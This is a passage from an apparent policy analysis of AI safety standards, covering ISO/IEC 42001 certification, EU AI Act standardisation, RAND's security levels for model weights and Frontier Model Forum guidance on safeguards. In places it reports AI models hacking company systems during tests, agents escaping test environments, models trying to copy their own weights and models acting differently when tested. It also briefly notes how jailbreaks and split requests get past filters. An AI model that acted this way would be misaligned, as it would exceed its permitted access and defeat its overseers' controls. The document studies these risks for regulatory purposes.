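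A companion text, ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), gives guidance on managing AI risk. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it contains recommendations rather than requirements, so companies cannot get a certificate for following it. It also lets each organisation decide what level of risk is acceptable.

### What a certificate covers

A company that wants ISO/IEC 42001 certification hires an outside firm to audit it. Accreditation bodies check the auditing firms. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) does this. One auditing firm, Sensiba, reports that ANAB examined its certification policies, procedures and performance before accrediting it for the standard.

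Schellman, another firm with ANAB accreditation, certified Anthropic in January 2025. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) describes the certificate as independent validation that it has a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks from its AI systems. A later Anthropic help page lists the certificate among the credentials for the company's commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API.

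Amazon Web Services (AWS) has held a certificate since November 2024. AWS lists four services within its scope: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, the workplace assistant Q Business, and two tools that extract text from documents and speech. An audit a year later produced no findings. The scope is defined by service, so a buyer cannot infer from it that auditors examined each Bedrock model's safeguards.

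The compliance company Speeki explains that certification attests to a systematic, documented and audited process, and does not mean that anyone has approved each AI system. In 2026, more than a year after Anthropic obtained its certificate, its Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A regulator therefore could not have relied on the certificate as evidence that Anthropic would contain its models. The hacks do not prove that Schellman audited badly, because a sound management system can still produce a poorly configured test.

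### A standard with a failure rate

IEC 61508 is a technical standard for electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when a chemical reactor overheats. It assigns each function a safety integrity level, which has a range of permitted failure rates.

Suppose the valve's level allows it to fail between once in 1,000 and once in 100 of the occasions when the plant needs it. If the reactor overheats once a year, the expected frequency of uncontrolled overheating at the weaker end of the band is:

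1 demand a year × 0.01 failures per demand = 0.01 a year

At the weaker end of the band, an accident would happen on average once a century, and at the stronger end once in a thousand years. An assessor who accepted these figures could use them in an ALARP judgement. If each accident would kill two people, moving from the weaker end to the stronger would save an average of 0.018 lives a year. The owner would have to make the improvement unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to that benefit.

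An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives an assessor no such figures. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts to get past each of two developers' safeguards. The first developer's safeguards stop 900 attempts and the second's stop 995. If both developers record the results, put a manager in charge and accept the remaining risk under their own criteria, both could hold the certificate, even though attackers get through the first developer's safeguards 20 times as often. Under a technical standard that allowed at most one success in 100 attempts, the first developer would fail and the second would pass.

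### What management systems are good for

There are still good reasons to want developers to have a certified management system. A requirement to review safeguards regularly will make sense even when today's jailbreaks no longer work. Auditors can also check management systems now, before researchers agree on how to measure a safeguard.

Assigning responsibility is also useful. In November, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen remarked that AI companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This is partly a failure of management. A company is more likely to know what its agents are doing if it names a person to monitor them and audits whether the monitoring happens.

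Safety engineers regard such procedures as a minimum. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, apply their experience of critical systems such as aircraft controls to frontier AI. In their view, nobody can trust a system without basic quality procedures and a record of its versions. A red-team result is of little use if the company cannot establish which model and which filter the team attacked.

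The main objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is that the organisation sets its own risk criteria, as it does under NIST's Risk Management Framework. A developer that tolerates a lot of risk can therefore meet the standard with weak safeguards.

The European Commission had a related objection when it considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. High-risk systems are those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it had ruled the standard unsuitable because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in how they define risk and in what their management systems are meant to achieve. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 has organisations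 manage risks and opportunities together, which is broader and can include risks to the business.

A regulator could remove much of this weakness by writing the risk criteria itself. For example, it might require developers to have a certified management system and to apply the regulator's limit on how often skilled testers may defeat a safeguard. The auditor would then check the company against a level of safety that the company had not set. Someone would still have to decide what the limit should be and how to test for it.

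### Why AI has no comparable figure

Bloomfield and Rushby separate two judgements that an assessor must make about a critical system: how safe it is, and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. For aircraft, the first might be a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per hour. The second might be 95% confidence, which means expecting to be wrong one time in twenty.

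Testing can establish a modest failure rate to that level of confidence. If a valve works every time in *n* independent tests, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 uses when:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 299

By the same reasoning, demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Aircraft engineers therefore cannot rely on testing alone and also need a strong understanding of how the system works and the conditions in which it will operate. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that applying everyday methods more diligently does not make them adequate for extreme risks.

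Frontier developers lack much of that understanding. They cannot trace how a model produces each answer, so they test it mainly from the outside, through red-teaming and similar methods that Bloomfield and Rushby say "deliver very low confidence". They also do not know every way customers will use a model, which makes it hard to list the hazards in advance. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. A performance level for AI may likewise have to apply to a safeguarded product rather than to a model in general.

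#### Attackers and repeated attempts

The filter that testers beat once in 200 attempts would fall within the band for the reactor valve. But the reactor does not try to overheat in a different way after the valve closes, whereas an attacker can rephrase a blocked request. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of success after 139 of them:

1 − 0.995¹³⁹ ≈ 0.50

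Real attempts are not independent. A company may ban the account after the tenth blocked request, which lowers the attacker's chances. Or the attacker may find a jailbreak that works almost every time and post it online, after which the original failure rate no longer applies. Like the AI Security Institute's jailbreak timings, a performance level would hold only for a particular kind of attacker and for a limited time.

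Testers also use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A useful standard would require tests whose results predict what happens outside the laboratory. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, call this external validity and include it in their proposal for a European task force on evaluation standards. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least*, summarises their other aims as internal validity, reproducibility and portability. Portability would let a regulator in one country use an evaluation from another.

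Even an excellent test can address the wrong danger. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, accidents involving modern aircraft have come from errors in the safety requirements or the analysis behind them, and none from a failure to check that the system met those requirements. They cite the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Similarly, an AI developer could have a filter that stops 99.9% of requests about chemical weapons but no protection against an agent that escapes from its test environment.

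Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting an independent guard around a component that engineers cannot verify. A nuclear plant's protection system, for instance, monitors temperature, pressure and a few other quantities without modelling the core in detail. An AI agent's guard could block every network connection that is not on an approved list. Engineers could specify and test such a guard much more easily than the model's intentions, so it is a promising subject for an early technical standard. The guard would do little to stop a user from obtaining dangerous instructions in ordinary text.

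### European standards for AI

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, do the main European drafting of standards, usually working together as CEN-CENELEC. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The European Commission asked them in 2023 for standards to support the AI Act, and revised the request in 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas: risk management, data, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

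The standards were due by August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported in April that they would not be ready until 2026. A newsletter on the work, adamleonsmith, attributes the delay to the subject's complexity, limited resources and the difficulty of reaching consensus in a large, diverse committee.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two organisations adopted in October 2025. A small group of existing experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in public consultation would skip the final formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The two organisations aimed to publish the standards by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members feared the changes could undermine consensus. CADE's *Commission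 prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* later reported that several standards were not expected until April 2027.

Lawmakers eventually postponed the deadlines for companies as well. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, the duties on high-risk systems apply from December 2027 for sensitive uses and from August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the delay was meant to allow time to put the standards and other support in place.

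EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the first standard from this programme to gain legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that providers who implement it gain a presumption of conformity with Article 17. EN 18286 therefore has far more authority than ISO/IEC 42001, but it too is a standard for managing an organisation, and its legal effect is limited to high-risk systems.

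The standards on robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity could be more specific. The Commission intends to judge drafts against a checklist under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, contain reproducible tests, and concern a product's properties more than the company's competence or resources. Those criteria are close to the definition of a technical standard. Officials applied them to all the drafts in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

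None of this work would give frontier developers a harmonised standard for catastrophic risk. The Commission's request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act, but not Article 55, which contains the duties for models with systemic risk. The standards could affect a frontier model indirectly, for instance when someone builds it into recruitment software, but the Code remains the main guide for its developer. Christoph calls the Code "a bridge, not a permanent foundation". He also describes AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. It would help a regulator decide which evaluators to trust, but it does not set a pass mark for the models they evaluate.

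### Who sits on the committees

CEN-CENELEC consists of 34 national standards bodies, and experts join JTC 21 by applying through the body in their country. Commission officials attend meetings as observers and advise on the law, but they do not draft the standards.

EU rules also provide for four groups that represent interests other than large companies. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the drafts on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The fourth group, which represents environmental interests, is less active.

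Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting. In response, the Commission cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's members. It added that the work needs industry's technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards.

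Outsiders have little way to settle this disagreement. The committee's internal platform shows which national body appointed an expert, but not the expert's employer. The code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations, and the working documents are confidential. An expert counted as independent in the survey could be a consultant with an AI company as a client, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to name their clients. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. A large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for years. The Commission helps to fund the four groups, but acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part remain a problem for them.

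On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up part of the complaint. She asked the Commission to improve transparency around the development of EU standards for AI (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission reviews a standard before giving it legal effect, which provides some protection against industry influence. It can refuse a standard that falls short of the Act, much as HSE can decline to recognise a trade body's guidance, but it cannot rewrite the technical content. Member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards. ISO/IEC 42001 has not had an equivalent review for use as frontier AI good practice in Britain, so a British regulator would have to carry out its own. It could start by asking the experts who wrote the text to declare who employed them.

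## Security levels for model weights and information security standards

Someone who steals the weights of a frontier model can run it without the developer's filters, account bans or monitoring. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running such a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A developer that keeps its weights private therefore has to prevent their theft, or its other safeguards against misuse will do little.

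Banks, armies and cloud companies have protected valuable data for decades, so AI developers can borrow existing standards and test methods. RAND adapted them to model weights.

### How RAND built its levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security posts. The others were six national security officials, six people from the security industry, four independent AI specialists who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats.

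With their help, RAND first defined five categories of attacker. It then drew on the interviews and published sources to list 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine groups that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to compromised suppliers, bribed staff and physical break-ins. RAND included a method if it found evidence of real use, if several experts said it had been used secretly, or if most of those who commented thought it was new but likely.

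The experts then helped to score how feasible each method was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence against a method generally belongs to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 for that method. RAND adjusted the lists of defences in further rounds of consultation, partly to add backup defences.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources or examples |
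|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but existing access |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, which can mount over 100 such operations a year |
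| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give priority |

RAND says an SL3 system can "likely" thwart the attackers it is meant to stop. For SL5, the highest level, RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim a system would thwart most of the attackers it is meant to stop.

In its analysis of the scores, RAND counts eight methods that are probably infeasible for the attackers in the first three rows but feasible for states, though it gives the number as about a dozen in its introduction. A company that has only defended itself against criminals may have no protection against these methods.

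### Security Level 3 in detail

SL3 covers attacks by a group of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to $1 million on one operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. SL3 also covers insiders, such as a disgruntled employee, because RAND judged that defending against them takes a comparable investment.

A developer at SL3 must have done everything at SL1 and SL2, including multifactor authentication, encryption of the weights and storage only on servers. RAND then adds measures such as these:

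- The company keeps the weights in centrally managed storage, on dedicated devices.
- Authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive operations can require approval from more than one person.
- People and automated systems monitor sensitive activity, and the company checks frequently for signs of a break-in.
- Guards or locks protect data centres at all times, and staff search the premises for intruders and unauthorised devices.
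- An insider-threat programme covers employees, and suppliers' security matches the company's own.
- An elite outside team, with substantial funding and access to the design and code, tries to defeat the defences.
- The company has two independent layers of security, so that a thief who gets through one still faces the other.

An inspector could check many of the listed measures on a visit, but others need interpretation because they use words like "frequently" and "substantial" instead of numbers. The list is still far more specific about what a developer should install than the EU Code is about filters against misuse.

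The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and disagreed about details at SL3. Above SL3 they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most and others calling that limit unnecessary or unworkable. HSE recognises good practice by consensus, and on this evidence a regulator could find consensus on SL1 and SL2, and perhaps on most of SL3.

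RAND says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The work is reasonably independent. Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for it, and RAND had the final say, although company staff made up much of the panel. One author worked at Pattern Labs, a security company, and one of the two peer reviewers came from outside RAND.

### How the Code uses RAND's work

Commitment 6 of the EU Code requires signatories to protect their models well enough to keep the systemic risks from theft or unauthorised release acceptable. They first write a Security Goal naming the attackers their defences should stop, which must include insiders and "non-state external threats". Samwald and colleagues define the latter as roughly ten experienced professionals with major existing infrastructure but no existing access, who spend several months and up to €1 million. Apart from the currency, this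 definition is nearly identical to RAND's description of the outside attackers at SL3.

Measure 7.3 of the Code also names RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* as an example of relevant guidance. A signatory must explain in its Model Report to the AI Office how far its security follows international standards or such guidance. It can comply by reporting that it follows RAND's guidance only in part. Still, the Code, which the European Commission has endorsed, now includes the attacker RAND describes.

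State attackers fall under the Code's "other expected threat actors", so each company decides whether it expects them. A developer of one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that it does not expect state attackers.

The definition of insiders is broader than RAND's and includes AI models that try to copy their own weights out of storage. That danger has seemed less remote since agents escaped from company tests in 2026.

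Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The commitment also ends when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

#### Objectives and measures

Appendix 4 of the Code pairs each security objective with one or more measures. The following are typical:

| Objective | Listed measure |
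|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy of the weights | A secure register of the devices and places that hold them |
| Prevent access during transport and storage | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a dedicated chip |
| Prevent access while the model is running | Confidential computing, in which hardware shields data during processing, as appropriate |
| Prevent unnecessary access through software | Explicit authorisation of people and programs, with a check at least every six months |
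| Keep out hostile recruits | Background checks on staff and contractors who might gain access |
| Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes, which isolate the model from other systems |
| Find gaps in network and physical access controls | Frequent red-teaming, as appropriate |
| Get outside confirmation if internal expertise is inadequate | Regular independent security reviews, as appropriate |

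An official with access to the company's records could check the encryption and the six-monthly review fairly easily. The provision on outside reviews is much weaker, because the company decides whether its own expertise is adequate. A company with a large security team could avoid outside review altogether, even though everyone on a large team can miss the same problem.

Appendix 4 does not exactly match any one RAND level. It includes confidential computing and tests of employees' integrity, which RAND first lists at SL4, but omits the two independent layers and the elite outside team of SL3. A signatory could therefore adopt every listed measure and still not reach SL3. The Code allows for this by treating the list as a minimum, so a signatory must do more if the listed measures would not stop the attackers named in the Security Goal.

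#### Equivalent alternatives

A signatory may replace a listed measure, for instance if the measure does not suit its computer systems. The alternative must achieve the same objective, and the signatory must justify the substitution in its Model Report.

The Code's rule on alternative measures is close to HSE's, but HSE requires an alternative to good practice to be at least as effective as the standard measure, while the Code compares the alternative with the objective. This difference matters because of how the objectives are worded. One is "reduction of the risk of model parameter exfiltration", meaning the risk that someone copies the weights out. The listed measure is to harden the software that has access to the weights, for example by limiting how fast data can leave. A much weaker measure would also reduce the risk somewhat, so it would meet the objective if read literally, whereas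 HSE would ask whether it worked as well as hardened software. Other objectives are too strict because they require "prevention" of unauthorised access, which no measure can guarantee.

The Security Goal limits the damage, because the defences as a whole must still stop the attackers specified in it. A British regulator could close the gap by requiring any alternative to be at least as hard for those attackers to defeat as the listed measure. Penetration testers could compare the two by attacking each with the same team and budget.

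### What general security certificates cover

Companies already use several general standards to show customers that they protect data. RAND considers existing security frameworks strong foundations, but wanted companies and policymakers to have a shared language that also covers attackers and results.

ISO/IEC 27001 is the information security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. As with that standard, a certificate covers a management system within a stated scope, and the company sets its own criteria for accepting risks. The company checks the controls it has chosen against the 93 listed in an annex to ISO/IEC 27001. A certificate for a chat service might not cover the computing cluster where the company trains its next model.

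A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, judged against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six to twelve months, so it is better evidence. For both types, the company describes its own system and controls, and the accountant does not simulate an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

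NIST publishes catalogues of individual controls, the largest of which is SP 800-53. American officials choose from it when they set requirements for government systems. FedRAMP High, for example, is a demanding selection for cloud services that handle sensitive but unclassified government data. SP 800-171 is a smaller set for contractors that hold such data. An "overlay" adapts a catalogue to a particular technology or threat. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI, including one for developers.

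RAND's security levels require much more than these standards. SP 800-171 or an equivalent is one item in a long list for SL3, as FedRAMP High is for SL4. To reach SL4, a developer with FedRAMP High approval would still need isolated storage for the weights, four independent layers of security and staff with experience of intelligence agencies, among other things. Even heavy spending does not guarantee security. RAND notes that American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches.

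#### The British code

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) addresses risks that ordinary software does not have, such as tampering with training data and hidden instructions in the material a model reads. Ministers intended it as the basis for a global standard at ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, which published a technical specification derived from it in April 2025. HSE may recognise European standards, so the ETSI specification has a clearer place in HSE's hierarchy than RAND's research does.

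Both are meant as a baseline for AI systems of every kind, so neither sets out how to defend weights against a foreign state determined to obtain them. The UK government also lets the organisations that operate AI systems choose controls according to several factors, including cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Under ALARP, by contrast, a company's appetite for risk is irrelevant, and cost matters only when it is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

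RAND criticises the flexibility of general security frameworks, which have moved away from fixed levels and now tend to let each organisation define its own requirements. This is reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but two companies can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security needs. If the public bears much of the loss, someone other than the company has to specify which attackers the defences must stop.

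### What developers claim

Little public information exists about how secure the leading developers are. The best-known claim is Anthropic's announcement in May 2025 that it was protecting Claude Opus 4 under its own AI Safety Level 3. The announcement concerned theft by capable non-state attackers. The standard excluded sophisticated insiders and state operations aimed specifically at the company. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so the shared number three is misleading, and a regulator would have to compare which attackers each definition covers.

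In the same month, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, a project on defences against the most capable states, estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might be starting on parts of SL4. She gave the estimate in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, and acknowledged that none of this was public. It is an informed guess, now a year and a half old, from someone who wants companies to do more. If it was right, several developers of the most capable models could not then have been confident of stopping a well-funded criminal gang.

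Large developers commonly have ISO/IEC 27001 certificates or SOC 2 reports for their commercial products. Both involve outside checks on ordinary security, but no developer appears to have published an independent assessment of its systems against RAND's levels. A full account of a developer's defences would help a thief, but the developer could still publish the level an assessor had tested for, the assessor's name and the systems in scope.

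Signatories to the Code must include any available outside security reviews in their Model Reports, subject to confidentiality. The AI Office may therefore already know more than the public about these companies' security, and could ask why one company's defences are weaker than another's.

### Work on the highest level

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". SL5 requires eight independent layers of security around the weights and, except in production use, a completely isolated network. RAND thought developers would need new hardware to run models for customers under these conditions, and would probably need help from national security agencies.

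Some of the people who developed the levels have since tried to make SL5 achievable. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), by Sella Nevo, RAND's lead author, proposes a US national effort to reach it. The SL5 Task Force is writing a technical roadmap and standard. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI laboratories, national security leaders, data centre operators and chip suppliers.

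An early version, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, started from the US Department of Defense's rules for cloud services that handle secret information. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) followed in March and was updated in June. It is a 43-control overlay on SP 800-53 and aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because a company that waits until a model is dangerous enough to need SL5 cannot build a secure data centre in a few weeks.

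One of its requirements is a physical limit on the rate at which data can leave the area that holds the weights. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the only exit passes 100 kilobytes a second:

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁵ bytes a second = 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 231 days

If a company limits output to 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who has beaten every other defence would need more than seven months to copy the whole model, which gives the company time to notice. Engineers can measure this limit and work out directly how much it slows a thief, whereas AI filters have no comparable performance level. The limit fails if a less secure copy exists elsewhere or if the thief can compress the file. It is also hard to apply to a popular service, which has to send its customers far more text than that. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether output limits were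 worthwhile.

The SL5 standard leaves some important questions open, including whether enough chips will meet its hardware requirements in time. There is also a conflict of interest, because laboratories that would have to pay for SL5 are helping to define it, though the involvement of national security staff provides some balance. SL5 does not yet count as good practice in HSE's sense, because no developer has shown that it can operate at that level.

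### Why security is closer to good practice

Security has several advantages over other safeguards as a candidate for recognition. The asset is a specific file, and its owner can know where every copy is. Theft is a definite event, although victims may not discover it. Independent specialists have spent decades breaking into computer systems, so a regulator would not have to rely on developers for all its expertise. RAND also starts by specifying an attacker, so a regulator can judge alternative measures against that attacker.

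HSE's preference for eliminating hazards over relying on procedures also applies to securing model weights. A storage system with no internet connection protects the weights even if employees forget their training. On this basis, a regulator comparing SL3 measures could prefer software that cannot export the weights to a rule that forbids staff from exporting them.

The weakest part of RAND's scheme is the link between the measures and the result. Experts judged that a certain list would probably stop a certain attacker, but nobody has measured how often systems with those defences lose their data. The layers illustrate the difficulty. If an attacker has a one in ten chance of beating any single layer, and the layers really are independent, the chance of beating *n* of them is:

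0.1ⁿ

This gives a chance of a breach of one in 100 for the two layers at SL3, one in 10,000 for the four at SL4 and one in 100 million for the eight at SL5. But if there is also a 1% chance that the attacker recruits an administrator who can switch off every layer, the overall risk stays at 1% or more, however many layers the company adds. An assessor would therefore learn more from looking for such shared weaknesses than from counting layers.

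Attackers' capabilities are also changing. RAND scored what each group could do in 2024 and warned that some scores might change substantially. Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. If one person with a good model can do the work of ten professionals, the definitions at SL3 and in the Code will still make sense, but many more people will meet them. A regulator that adopted the levels would need to have the scores redone regularly.

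Protecting the weights is not enough if a rival can steal the knowledge of how to build them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's security levels to the techniques behind AI progress. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance, so a stolen technique can save a competitor years of work. Such knowledge leaks through conversations and conference talks as well as computers, and the researchers identify 44 ways of acquiring it. They find that the two lowest levels closely match industry best practice, while the two highest would restrict AI researchers' travel and communication and might need government support.

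Above all, someone has to decide which models need which level, a question RAND deliberately left open. Its levels describe what it would probably take to stop a given attacker, but not whether a given model is dangerous enough to justify the expense. Under ALARP, that decision would require estimating the harm a thief could do with the model and the cost of each further level. These estimates would be roughest for SL4 and SL5, where the experts disagreed most about benefits and costs.

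## Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum and from multistakeholder bodies

HSE may recognise guidance agreed by a body that represents a sector, such as a trade federation or a professional institution. For frontier AI, the closest match is the Frontier Model Forum ("the Forum"), a non-profit organisation that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Partnership on AI also includes universities, civil society groups and media organisations, so it does not represent developers as a sector. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have also written guidance, but HSE's category would not cover it because they do not represent any part of the industry. A regulator with HSE's power to approve codes written by others could still use it.

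### Who runs the Forum

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum's four founders in May 2024. The Forum's *Publications*, a dated list of its documents and news, announces no new members after that, so neither xAI nor any Chinese developer appears to belong.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, member companies fund the Forum through fees and have representatives on the board that oversees it. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation under US tax law, a category that includes trade associations. It says it does not lobby, but it comments on official drafts, including the first version of NIST's guidance on misuse, and it testified to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026.

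Outsiders have a smaller formal role in the Frontier Model Forum than its founders promised. *Our purpose*, which dates from the Forum's launch, describes the companies' plan to set up an advisory board within months, with members from a range of backgrounds. In September 2024 the Forum was still promising a global advisory board that would include academia and civil society. Its description of its governance in September 2026 does not mention one.

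By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports. The reports on safeguards and on outside assessment list no outside reviewers, but each ends by inviting comments by email. This is a weaker check than the consultation HSE must hold before it approves a code.

### The Forum on safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the safeguards that members use or are researching. The dangers it covers are weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in harmful ways or improve themselves. The Forum sorts the safeguards into five types and openly acknowledges their limitations.

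| Type of safeguard | Examples | Limitation the Forum acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the model can do | Filtering the training data; making a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge | The model may infer what is missing, and a little further training may restore what it unlearned |
| Shaping how it behaves | Training it to refuse harmful requests | Jailbreaks work, and a few dozen harmful training examples can undo the refusals |
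| Detecting misuse and intervening | Filters on requests and answers; "probes" that look for warning signs in the model's internal activity; human review | Attackers can split a request into innocent-looking steps or spread it over several accounts |
| Controlling access | Identity checks; staged release; sandboxes | Checks on users conflict with privacy and convenience |
| Helping others to defend themselves | Sharing information about threats; supporting the screening of DNA orders | The developer is often not the main actor |

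HSE would look first to the safeguards in the top row, because they remove the hazard at source. The Forum says developers currently rely more on safeguards added after deployment because they can implement and assess these more reliably. It also points out that deleting all the biological knowledge an attacker might use would make a model much less useful for vaccine research. HSE would consider both reasons, since the 1974 Act requires hazards to be eliminated only so far as is reasonably practicable. But an inspector would want to see how much each developer had tried to remove, which the Forum does not report.

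#### The missing performance level

The Forum explains that every filter involves a trade-off between recall, the share of dangerous requests it catches, and precision, the share of blocked requests that really were dangerous. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 seek help with a nerve agent. On a strict setting, its filter catches 99.5% of these and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless requests, or about 1,000 a day. Its precision is:

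99.5 ÷ (99.5 + 999.9) ≈ 9%

On a lenient setting, the filter wrongly blocks 100 harmless requests a day and catches 90 of the dangerous ones, so precision rises to about 47%. Far fewer customers complain, but ten dangerous requests get through each day instead of one every two days. Under ALARP, the developer would have to keep the strict setting unless refusing another 900 harmless requests a day was grossly disproportionate to stopping nine or ten more dangerous ones, which would be hard to argue if the requests were about nerve agents. The Forum leaves the choice to each developer, whose decision may depend on its resources and risk tolerance.

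The Forum has more definite advice on testing. It recommends testing safeguards separately, which shows which one is weak, and together, which can reveal gaps between components that work well alone. It adds that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, for instance by letting them send more requests or examine the model's weights. The results should then overstate the danger, if anything. For a regulator, this practice usefully suggests that demanding tests are already practicable.

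Elsewhere, the Frontier Model Forum discusses methods in use alongside experimental ones, mostly in terms of what developers "may" or "could" do, so a regulator would struggle to tell which are established. In an earlier report on testing models for dangerous capabilities, the Forum explained that it was giving a field-wide perspective, not describing any single company's method. Before treating any of this as established practice, a regulator would have to ask each company which of the described safeguards it uses.

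#### Outside assessment

In the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Forum gives three reasons for a developer to bring in outsiders:

- **Confirmation.** Assessors repeat the developer's tests, review its methods or examine its reasoning. They usually repeat only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold.
- **Robustness.** Assessors choose their own methods or attack the safeguards, which can expose risks that the developer's tests would miss.
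- **Supplementation.** Specialists such as biologists help the developer to design or run its own tests.

The Forum's passage on reviewing a developer's reasoning would help an inspector. It lists common mistakes, including treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety and assuming that attackers will not try simple techniques. The Forum also warns that documents show how a company intends its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work under pressure.

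The guidance suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, while a model near or past one "might benefit" from robustness testing as well. It gives no firmer rule about when to use each kind of assessment. The EU Code, by contrast, requires signatories to bring in independent external evaluators unless one of two exceptions applies.

The Forum is also looser than the Code about who counts as independent. It says a company's own staff can carry out open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams responsible for testing and safeguards. Their employer still pays them and can overrule them, and they would not count as independent under the Code.

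The Forum describes the report as covering current and emerging practices "rather than prescribed standards", which it says do not yet exist. It promised a follow-up relating its terms to existing standards for testing and accreditation, but its publication list shows none up to July 2026.

### What members undertake to do

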